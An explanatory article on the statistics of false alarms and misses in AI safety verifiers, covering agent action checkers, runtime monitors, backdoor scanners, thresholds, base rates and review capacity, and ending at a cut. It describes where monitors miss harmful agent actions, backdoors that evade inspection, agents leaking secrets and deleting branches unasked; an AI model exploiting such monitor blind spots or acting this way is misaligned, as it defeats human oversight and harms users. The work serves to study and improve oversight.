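# False Alarms and Missed Anomalies in AI Safety Verifiers

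## What a safety verifier decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety verifier is any procedure that inspects an AI model, or something the model does, and returns a verdict, usually pass or flag. Some verifiers examine a model before its developer releases it. Others, called monitors, run while people are using the model and check one input, output or action at a time. A verifier can be wrong by flagging something harmless, which is a false alarm, or by passing something harmful, which is a miss. How many of each a developer can tolerate depends on how serious the consequences of each mistake are, how rare real harm is and how many cases the verifier checks.

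One everyday example involves a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked such an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can be stored on the programmer's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Claude Code now has an optional mode in which a language model checks such commands before they run and blocks or allows them. The model would block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

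The block is correct if the user meant only the local branches, but it is a false alarm if the user also wanted the old branches on the server deleted. The command is the same in both cases, so the checker can only infer what the user wanted from the user's messages. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized, so it tends to block doubtful commands.

| | The action is harmless | The action is harmful |
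|---|---|---|
| **The checker passes it** | Correct pass | Miss (false negative) |
| **The checker flags it** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct flag |

A flag is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that watches agents, tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review. The flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

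### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a checker sees 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 18 of the harmful actions and passes the other 2. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless actions and passes the other 931.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Harmful cases as a share of all cases | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| False-alarm rate | Flagged harmless cases as a share of all harmless cases | 49 / 980 = 5% |
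| Miss rate | Passed harmful cases as a share of all harmful cases | 2 / 20 = 10% |
| Precision | Correct flags as a share of all flags | 18 / 67 = 27% |

The false-alarm rate differs from the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. Here the false-alarm rate is only 5%, but 73% of the flags are wrong, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1 and even a small share of them outnumbers the 18 correct flags. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. This checker gives the right verdict on 94.9% of actions, while one that passed everything would be right on 98% and stop nothing. Many papers report recall, also called the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

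Nobody can work out these rates from the verdicts alone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar checker at OpenAI and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where the agent can do little damage. The checker reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7, a flag rate of about 1%. The 7 could all be false alarms, and the 713 could contain misses. Measuring either error requires separate evidence of which actions were harmful, usually from people who label cases by hand or from test cases that researchers have built to be harmful. Harmful cases from real use are scarce. For one of its tests, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions for estimating false alarms but only 52 real dangerous ones for estimating misses.

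### Thresholds, and what only a better detector can do

Most detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold. *Beyond detection rate* briefly describes the standard model of this, which comes from signal detection theory. Harmful cases score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions of scores overlap. With a threshold anywhere in the overlap, the detector flags some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones.

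With a lower threshold for flagging, the checker in the example might catch all 20 harmful actions but raise 196 false alarms instead of 49. With a higher threshold, it might raise only 5 false alarms but miss 8 harmful actions. Precision would be 9% at the lower threshold and 71% at the higher one, even though the underlying detector is the same.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on evaluation methods, cautions that this area doesn't indicate which threshold to use.

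When both spreads are bell curves of equal width, the trade-off has an exact form. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, states it for a gate that decides whether an AI system may modify itself. Let *m* be the miss rate, Δ the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The best possible detector then has

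false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(*m*) + Δ).

Some values of this formula:

| Miss rate | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 1% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

Only the threshold changes down each column, so reducing misses brings more false alarms. The detector improves across each row, and false alarms fall while the miss rate stays the same. Separation can be very poor in practice. Scrivens reports values of Δ between 0.059 and 0.091 for three self-modifying systems. If the bell-curve assumption holds there, a 10% miss rate would mean a false-alarm rate of at least 88%, which is hardly better than flagging 90% of cases at random.

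Real detectors differ this much. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on agents that go rogue, compared a guard that looks for fixed patterns with a language model acting as judge. The pattern guard caught 86% of rogue cases and raised false alarms on 78% of harmless ones. The language model caught 95.4%, with false alarms on 5.6%. Adjusting the pattern guard's threshold could not have matched that, because a threshold that raises fewer false alarms also catches fewer rogue cases. At the test set's base rate of 8.1%, precision was about 60% for the language model and 9% for the pattern guard.

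Checkers often improve when they have better information. For example, a command that discards unsaved changes looks the same whether or not there are any to lose, but a checker that can see the state of the repository can tell the difference. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company gave its checker this kind of context after the safety group Apollo Research had attacked it, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement gives no matching false-alarm rates, so some of the gain may have come from making the checker stricter.

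### Judging a model and judging an action

The branch checker judges one action at a time. If it raises a false alarm, the action is retried or someone briefly checks it, and if it misses a harmful action, that one action goes through. Other verifiers judge a whole model, so a false alarm can delay a release and a miss exposes every user to the fault.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers methods for scanning entire models for backdoors. Some analyse the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while others try to reconstruct the trigger. Either way, the scanner has to find signs of the behaviour without having observed it. A monitor has an easier job because it receives the trigger and only has to recognise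 it as an attack. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay on spotting inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, the Alignment Research Center expects recognising an attack to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor before its trigger appears.

That expectation has theoretical support. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can use cryptographic tools to plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the model alone will reveal. The paper therefore studies detection at runtime. In its formal game, the defender receives either a clean model with a random input or a backdoored model with its trigger, each with 50% probability, and has to say which it received. That base rate suits a mathematical definition but is far higher than almost any working monitor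 will meet.

Monitors can also flag an action correctly but too late to stop it. The Claude Code checker checks a command before it runs. OpenAI's monitoring service works alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that an action may already have finished by the time the service raises a concern.

### Two kinds of benign structure

Some false alarms are noise. Many others are caused by what we can call benign structure, which is a harmless regularity or unusual event that resembles the sign a verifier checks for.

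A harmless regularity can look like a fault. Some backdoor scanners search for small patterns that can flip a model's answer. They also find natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that arise in ordinary training without anyone planting them. If the scanner's task is to detect tampering, flagging a natural trojan is a false alarm, though the weakness may still be worth fixing. In coding, installing a software package means fetching and running outside code, which is also what an attack looks like. Because such regularities recur, a developer who has seen one can write an exception for it, as Anthropic does for packages already listed in a project's requirements.

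Some verifiers learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it, so they can also raise false alarms on events that are harmless but new. When a team moves its code to a different server, for example, the agent's first upload there matches nothing in the record. No one can write the exception in advance, because no one knows what the next new event will be. Adding the upload to the record prevents a repeat of that alarm, but not alarms about other new events. Examining how the model processes an input, instead of how odd the input looks, doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs.

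This distinction matters when a developer tries to repair a verifier. If the verifier flags harmless regularities, the developer needs to define real faults more precisely. If it flags novelty, the problem is that unfamiliarity and danger are different properties, so a detector built to measure unfamiliarity may provide little information about danger.

### One-sided error

A designer may decide that one of the two errors is intolerable and build the verifier to avoid it. A verifier has one-sided error if it can make only one of the two errors, or if its design brings the rate of one close to zero by allowing more of the other.

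Scrivens describes a gate of this kind for self-modifying systems, which passes a change only if it can prove the change safe. In the simplest version, the proof uses two numbers: the distance *m* from the system's current behaviour to the nearest unsafe behaviour, and a bound *L* on how much behaviour can shift per unit of change in the system's parameters. Any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe, and the gate rejects everything larger, including many harmless changes. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate passed 35.2% of safe changes, which is a false-alarm rate of about 65%. Its miss rate was zero if the estimate of *L* was right, but this covers only what the proof's formal definition counts as "unsafe", and the gate would miss harms outside that definition.

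Having no misses does not by itself make a verifier useful, because a verifier that flags everything has none. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write programs that check the work of AI agents. In one batch, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs, depending on the condition, rejected every piece of work they checked, good or bad. These programs produced 93.3–95.5% of all wrongful rejections.

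Designs can also lean toward missing anomalies. A filter that blocks only exact copies of known malicious files almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses every new attack. A design can also lean in one direction at first and correct later. In two-stage screening, a first check that uses little compute flags freely, and a second check that uses more examines only the flagged cases. The Claude Code checker works this way, and its first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking".

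### What "accept" means

The literature has no common vocabulary for these verdicts, and the word "accept" causes the most confusion. In most work on gates and graders, accepting something means passing it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, studies programs that grade a model's answers during training, and calls it a false positive when the grader accepts a wrong answer, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. One deliberately faulty mathematics grader had a false-positive rate of 83%. A reader who took this for a false-alarm rate would conclude that the grader was far too strict, when it actually accepted most wrong answers.

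The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses "accept" in the opposite sense. It proposes a verifier for circuits, which are simple models of computation, that have a certain very surprising property. Given a suitable hint, the verifier accepts a circuit when it finds structure that could explain the property, so acceptance corresponds to a flag. In a comment on the paper's conjecture, Eric Neyman, a researcher at the center, refers to circuits that the verifier "doesn't flag". But the backdoor detector described by Christiano and colleagues at the same center outputs "accept" for a clean input and "reject" for a trigger.

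| Work | What the verifier accepts | "Accept" means | A wrongful acceptance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | An answer that looks correct | Pass | A miss |
| Scrivens | A modification that looks safe | Pass | A miss |
| Christiano and colleagues | An input that looks free of a trigger | Pass | A miss |
| Alignment Research Center | A circuit with explanatory structure | Flag | A false alarm |

The meaning of "true positive rate" also changes between papers. Scrivens uses it for the share of safe changes that the gate passes, so a high value means few false alarms. In a paper on monitors, it is usually the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, so a high value means few misses. Before comparing numbers from two papers, a reader has to check what each verifier counts as a positive.

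## How the tolerable false-alarm rate depends on cost, rarity and volume

Suppose a checker estimates that an action is harmful with probability *p*. Flagging the action costs the developer something if it was harmless, and passing it costs something if it was harmful. Write C_fa for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × C_fa < *p* × C_miss,

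which rearranges to

*p* > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a false alarm wastes a dollar of a programmer's time and a miss destroys $10,000 of work, the checker should block any action whose probability of harm exceeds 1 in 10,001, even one that is 99.98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about a bank, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan's version of the rule also allows for the costs of correct verdicts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that we can always subtract those costs to get back to the simple form above.

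### Where rarity enters the rule

Costs set the threshold, but *p* itself depends on how rare harm is. Bayes' rule states this most simply in odds. The odds that an action is harmful, after the checker has examined it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence accompanies harmful actions than harmless ones. With a base rate π, the rule becomes: flag when

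likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × C_fa/C_miss.

If one action in a million is harmful and a miss costs as much as 10,000 false alarms, an alarm is justified only when the evidence is at least 100 times as likely to appear when an action is harmful as when it is harmless. This threshold depends on the base rate and the relative cost of a miss only through their product. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the base rate has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false alarm.

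Developers often train detectors on data that is about half harmful, because real examples of harm are too rare to learn from. To be read as a probability, such a detector's score has to be corrected to the base rate where it is used, and Elkan gives a formula for this. Suppose a detector trained on balanced data puts the probability of harm at 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1. If only one action in a million is harmful, the corrected odds are about 1 to 1,000, or a probability of 0.1%. That still justifies a flag if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

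The number of actions, *N*, appears nowhere in the rule. If *f* is the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, the total expected cost is

*N* × [(1 − π) × *f* × C_fa + π × *m* × C_miss].

*N* multiplies both terms equally, so the same threshold minimizes cost for a thousand actions or a billion. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) state more generally that the best classifier depends only on the ratio of the two products of base rate and cost.

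The tolerable false-alarm rate also depends on the detector. The table below uses the bell-curve model from the previous section. It assumes that harmful and harmless scores are four standard deviations apart and that one action in a million is harmful.

| Cost of one miss, counted in false alarms | Flag if the probability of harm exceeds | Cheapest false-alarm rate | Miss rate at that threshold |
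|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.0008% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 20% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 20% | 0.08% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 62% | 0.0008% |

The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore varies, even for one detector and one base rate. *AgentForesight* (2026), which tests AI auditors on runs of multi-agent systems, counts an auditor as deployable if it raises false alarms on at most 20% of safe runs and identifies the faulty step in at least half of the unsafe ones. Setting such a limit requires judging how bad false alarms are compared with misses. If 1% of runs were unsafe and an auditor caught them all, about 95% of its alarms would still be false at a 20% false-alarm rate.

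### Fixing one error and minimising the other

Often nobody can put a number on C_miss, and the base rate is a guess. An older statistical approach needs neither. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguish two errors, rejecting a hypothesis when it is true and accepting it when it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the action is harmless, so the first error is a false alarm and the second is a miss. Their criterion is to fix the false-alarm rate at a chosen level and then choose the test with the fewest misses among all tests with that rate.

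They also proved that the best test flags exactly those cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, which is determined by the chosen false-alarm rate. The proof compares this test with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Apart from the cases that both flag, the two tests flag equally many harmless cases. But the cases that only the best test flags have likelihood ratios above the constant, and those that only the rival flags have ratios below it, so the best test catches at least as many harmful cases.

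The cost rule also flags a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, so the two approaches lead to the same family of detectors. They differ in how the designer picks the constant. Neyman and Pearson were explicit that this choice couldn't be settled mathematically, and wrote that how to balance the two kinds of error "must be left to the investigator". They cited Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are.

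The Neyman-Pearson criterion has two limits that matter for safety verifiers. First, Neyman and Pearson show that the best test against one alternative may be a poor test against another, so a monitor that is optimal for catching stolen passwords can be weak at catching sabotage. Second, the criterion limits how often a test rejects true hypotheses over many cases, but it doesn't establish whether a particular rejection is right. When harm is rare, most rejections can be wrong even if the test rejects no more than one in a hundred true hypotheses.

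### Precision when harm is rare

The rest of this section uses a hypothetical example in which a company's agents carry out 100 million actions a day, and one in a million is harmful. The checker has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10%.

| | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 99,999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged | about 500,000 | 90 |
| Passed | about 99.5 million | 10 |

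Precision is 90 out of roughly 500,090, or about 0.02%. One flag in 5,557 is correct.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Each catch comes with about 5,556 false alarms, so flagging is worthwhile overall if a miss costs more than that many false alarms. This condition is easy to meet if a false alarm only makes an agent choose another command, at a cost of a few cents. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the company needs about 42,000 hours of review a day, or more than 5,000 full-time reviewers.

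Axelsson (2000) examined this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which considers programs that read a computer network's logs and raise an alarm on signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. The site produces a million log records a day and has about two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, about two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000.

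| False-alarm rate per event | Share of intrusions detected | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% hardly changes precision, while letting the false-alarm rate rise a hundredfold ruins it. Axelsson concluded that what limits an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, and that a useful one would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per event. He set the bar there because he assumed the officer would stop trusting a detector if half its alarms or more were false. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, only studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested to him that even 50% was generous. (A later section takes up what frequent false alarms do to reviewers.)

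Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the target. A year earlier, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he had doubted that even these could reach it. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and wrote that proving such detectors hopeless would take as much work as proving them adequate.

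The argument shows that a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still have very poor precision. Whether poor precision makes the detector worthless again depends on the costs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes changing the response, not the detector, through policies that involve waiting before acting.

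### What brings volume back

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions, which would lower the base rate. If traffic grows tenfold while the number of harmful actions stays fixed, the base rate falls to a tenth, and the false-alarm rate has to fall tenfold to keep precision the same. Precision doesn't change with volume if harmful actions grow in proportion to traffic.

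Volume also matters directly when costs don't grow in proportion to it, most often because the number of reviewers is fixed. If reviewers can check *R* flags a day and there are *N* actions a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most about *R*/*N*. With 1,000 reviews and 100 million actions a day, that is 0.001%, which is 1/500 of the rate in the example.

If the company keeps the 0.5% rate, the reviewers can open only 1,000 of the 500,090 flags each day. If they choose at random, they find 0.18 harmful actions a day on average, or one every five or six days. Suppose the company instead raises the threshold until only about 1,000 harmless actions a day score above it. In the bell-curve model, the miss rate rises from 10% to 66%, but the flags now include 34 harmful actions, and the reviewers can see nearly all of them. They find almost 200 times as many harmful actions as before, despite the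 higher miss rate. The exact figure depends on the bell curves being accurate far out in their tails, which they may not be, but raising the threshold still helps as long as actions with higher scores are more likely to be harmful.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% while keeping the miss rate at 10% would require a better detector, one whose average scores for harmful and harmless actions are about 5.5 standard deviations apart instead of about 3.9. The error rates of the language-model judge in *StepShield* correspond to a distance of about 3.3.

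If a single flag shut down every agent at once, a developer might want the stricter guarantee that the whole fleet will almost never raise a false alarm. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains that a fixed threshold can't guarantee this, because with enough tests some harmless case will exceed it. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk α by the number of tests. If each of *N* harmless actions has at most an α/*N* chance of causing a flag, the chance of any false alarm is at most α, even if the errors are correlated. To keep the risk at 5% per day over 100 million daily actions, the false-alarm rate per action has to be 1 in 2 billion.

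Volume has a more gradual effect when each additional alarm costs more than the one before. Staff already on duty may handle the first thousand alarms of the day, but the next hundred thousand require new staff or delay customers' work, and at some point customers switch the checker off. The cost rule still works, but C_fa becomes the cost of one more alarm at the current number of alarms, and that cost rises with traffic. For instance, if total cost grows with the square of the number of alarms, ten times the traffic at the same false-alarm rate costs 100 times as much. The lowest-cost threshold therefore rises as the service grows, and the miss rate rises with it.

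Misses accumulate too. The example has 10 a day, and the same checker at a billion actions a day would let 100 through. A company, or a regulator, may care about the total amount of harm and not the harm per action. Suppose the limit is 10 misses a day, and the company still has 1,000 reviews a day. Both rates then have to fall in proportion to traffic:

| Actions a day | Highest false-alarm rate | Highest miss rate | Separation needed (standard deviations) |
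|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.001% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1% | 7.1 |
| 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 8.3 |

No threshold can satisfy the limits on both misses and false alarms for long. The company has to improve the detector, hire reviewers or make harmful actions rarer. If the model attempts harm a tenth as often, the tolerable miss rate is ten times as high, but the limit on false alarms stays the same.

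### Reviewers that grow with traffic

The limit *R*/*N* assumes that *R* is fixed. If review capacity grows in proportion to traffic, *N* cancels again and the tolerable rate is the share of actions that the reviewers can handle. Human teams rarely grow in proportion to traffic, but AI review capacity can.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) tests fast models that read web requests and either close them as harmless or escalate them to a second tier. The cheapest, Jev, costs $25.59 per million requests. On a site that receives ten million requests a day, using Jev to read them all would cost roughly $93,000 a year, and using a larger model, Clef, would cost $614,000. These requests are short, at most 1,000 characters when harmless, and checking an agent's action with its full history would cost more. At Jev's price for short requests, rechecking the 500,000 daily false alarms in the worked example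 would cost about $13 a day.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter of this sort for attempts to get Claude models to bypass their safeguards. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which its verdicts did not affect users, a first check passed about 5.5% of queries to a second model. The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries. At 100 million queries a day, that would mean 5.5 million second checks and 50,000 refusals. No human team could do that many second checks, and a team limited to 1,000 reviews a day could not review every refusal. The filter can run at these rates because a model does the second check and nobody has to read each refusal. A later section works through how two such stages combine.

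AI reviewers move the bottleneck but may not eliminate it. Jev's threshold in *Escalate or Close* sends 5% of harmless requests to the next tier, which at ten million requests a day is about 500,000 escalations. If the next tier is a person, *R*/*N* applies there. An AI reviewer also raises its own false alarms, so putting one behind a noisy checker doesn't automatically clear the queue. In *AgentForesight*'s tests of AI auditors, the specially trained auditor raised false alarms on 2.37% of safe runs, but two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4.1, did so on 43.2% and 85.8%.

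### Limiting the false share of flags

Instead of limiting the number of false alarms, a developer can limit the share of flags that are false. If precision has to be at least *q*, the false-alarm rate can be at most

π/(1 − π) × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

This precision limit depends on the base rate but not on *N*. In the worked example, making half of the flags correct requires a false-alarm rate of 0.00009%, or about 90 false alarms a day alongside 90 catches. That is stricter than the review limit of 0.001%, at which reviewers would still see roughly 11 false alarms for every catch. With enough traffic, the review limit becomes the stricter one. At 10 billion actions a day and the same base rate, a capacity of 1,000 reviews a day would allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.00001%, while the precision limit would still be 0.00009%.

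The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false. The classic method for controlling it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) describes and then extends. The procedure uses each action's p-value, which is the probability that a harmless action would score at least as high. It sorts *N* actions from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most α times its position divided by *N*, and flags that action and all those before it. If many actions look suspicious, the p-value cut-off rises, because more true catches make the false ones a smaller share of the flags.

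The procedure needs all the p-values at once, so it suits a nightly audit. A monitor that has to decide on each command before the command runs can't use it. Javanmard and Montanari study the online version of the problem, in which each threshold may depend only on earlier decisions. One safe option is to give each test a smaller share of the error budget α than the last, such as half for the first test, a quarter for the second and so on. But the shares soon become so small that the monitor hardly ever flags anything.

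Foster and Stine invented a better method, alpha investing, which lets the budget recover. The monitor starts with a small stock of permitted error, called "alpha-wealth". Each test that raises no flag uses up some of this stock, and a laxer threshold uses more. Each flag adds a fixed amount back. Javanmard and Montanari proved that a broad class of such rules keeps the false discovery rate below α at every point in the stream, provided that the p-values of harmless cases are independent of the others.

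The method works poorly when harm is rare. In the example, a monitor with a 10% miss rate makes one true catch per 1.1 million actions. If each flag earns back at most 0.05, the monitor can sustain an average threshold of about 1 in 22 million per action. The precision formula above gives nearly the same number for 95% precision (1 in 21 million), because the base rate limits both. At that threshold the monitor would catch less than 90% of harm, so it would earn less and need an even stricter threshold. Ramdas and colleagues call the end of this process "alpha-death", when the wealth is practically gone and the procedure permanently stops making discoveries. They also describe an opposite failure, "piggybacking", in which a run of good catches earns enough wealth to allow a string of bad flags. Their remedy is to give old decisions less and less weight, which also lets a monitor with no wealth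 abstain for a while and start again.

On a day when no agent does anything harmful, every flag is false. Even one flag then makes the false share 100%, so controlling the false discovery rate is the same as controlling the chance of any false alarm. Javanmard and Montanari also warn that the guarantee covers the average share of false flags. With few flags, the actual share can be well above that average.

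The independence condition is hard for AI monitors to meet, because one agent's actions resemble each other and so do the monitor's mistakes about them. *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021) presents a method that holds under any dependence between tests. The method also lets the user revise a verdict until a deadline, a middle option between deciding at once and waiting for an audit. It therefore suits a service that reviews agents' actions afterwards better than one that blocks commands.

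### Many checks in one session

Users experience false alarms per session rather than per action. If a harmless session contains *k* actions, each with an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Actions in a session | At a 0.5% rate per action | At a 0.005% rate per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 63% | 1% |
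| 1,000 | 99% | 5% |

A false alarm that only interrupts the agent for a moment is a nuisance. If any alarm ends the session, a checker with a 0.5% false-alarm rate per step causes nearly two-thirds of 200-step tasks to fail.

Real errors are not independent. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested this in an experiment where one AI agent repeatedly asks another for a secret, such as an access token, over up to 20 rounds. Before each reply, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the second agent's internal activations) predicts whether that agent is about to reveal the secret. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. If errors were independent, 69% of these episodes would have contained an alarm. Only 59% did, because alarms clustered in certain episodes, but halting on any alarm would still have stopped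 most harmless episodes.

The experiment also shows how much precision depends on the base rate. In the test episodes with the larger model, in which a peer pressed for the secret, 38 of 1,825 calls leaked it, a base rate of 2%. The probe caught 82% of the leaks, and 24% of its flags were correct. If only one call in a million leaked the secret and the probe's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.002%.

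Published rates are hard to compare unless they use the same unit. Axelsson raised this problem about log records and events, and it also applies to AI monitors, where the unit may be a token, a command, a conversation or a whole task. A 1% false-alarm rate per task is far better than 1% per command, because a task can contain many commands.

### Verifying a low rate

Showing with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is at most 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless cases, none of them flagged. A checker that flags none of *n* harmless cases may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no flags would be (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) took this "rule of three" from the statistician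 Hanley and, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications.

| Rate to establish | Harmless cases needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 22 million | 66 million |
| 1 in 2 billion | 6 billion |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a checker whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.001% would get through 300,000 cases without a flag only one time in twenty. To have a fair chance of passing, its true rate must be several times lower than the rate the test is meant to establish. One flag in the test raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

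Test sets in AI research are often far smaller. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports 100% precision for a monitor that checks whether agents follow rules such as asking for consent, because it raised no alarm on 50 harmless dialogues in each case study. Zero alarms in 50 dialogues is consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. At 6%, the monitor's precision would be 14% if 1% of real dialogues broke a rule and it caught them all.

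The bound works for misses too, but harmful cases are much harder to collect, so a developer who wants to show that both rates are low will usually run out of harmful examples first. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions for one test of its command checker, enough to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.03% if the checker flagged none of them. With the 52 real dangerous actions, Anthropic could not establish a miss rate below about 6%, even if the checker caught every one.

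Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, show how wide the resulting uncertainty can be. One of them had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test was new and had screened 13,000 babies before her without a positive result. If its false-alarm rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder, but if the rate was at the upper bound of 3/13,000, her chance of having it was 1.7%.

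Smith and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate by combining the data with a prior estimate of how good such tests usually are. Their main prior was equivalent to having already seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding 13,000 clean results lowered the estimated rate to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Other reasonable priors gave false-alarm rates from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 30,000, corresponding to chances of about 1% to 11%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy, so the test's first positive was false.

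*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound in a later calculation may backfire, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". A reviewer who assumes the worst false-alarm rate is being cautious about false alarms but not about harm, because they will conclude that a flag means almost nothing and may dismiss a correct one.

All of this assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Axelsson suspected that they did not in the best-known trial of intrusion detectors, which Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. When the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He conjectured that this was because the harmless background traffic had not changed, so none of it was new to the detectors. Testing a checker on more copies of last month's traffic would not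 show how it responds to next month's.

### Does an enormous cost of a miss justify flagging everything?

Under the cost rule, a higher C_miss justifies more false alarms. If a miss could be a catastrophe, C_miss is enormous and the threshold moves close to zero, but this alone isn't enough to conclude that the verifier should flag everything.

The average cost of a miss depends on how likely the worst outcome is, as well as how large it is. Suppose one harmful action in 10,000 would lead to a $10 billion disaster and the rest do little damage. The disaster then adds $1 million to the expected cost of a miss. If each false alarm costs $1, this case matches the middle row of the first table, where the cheapest false-alarm rate is 2.3%.

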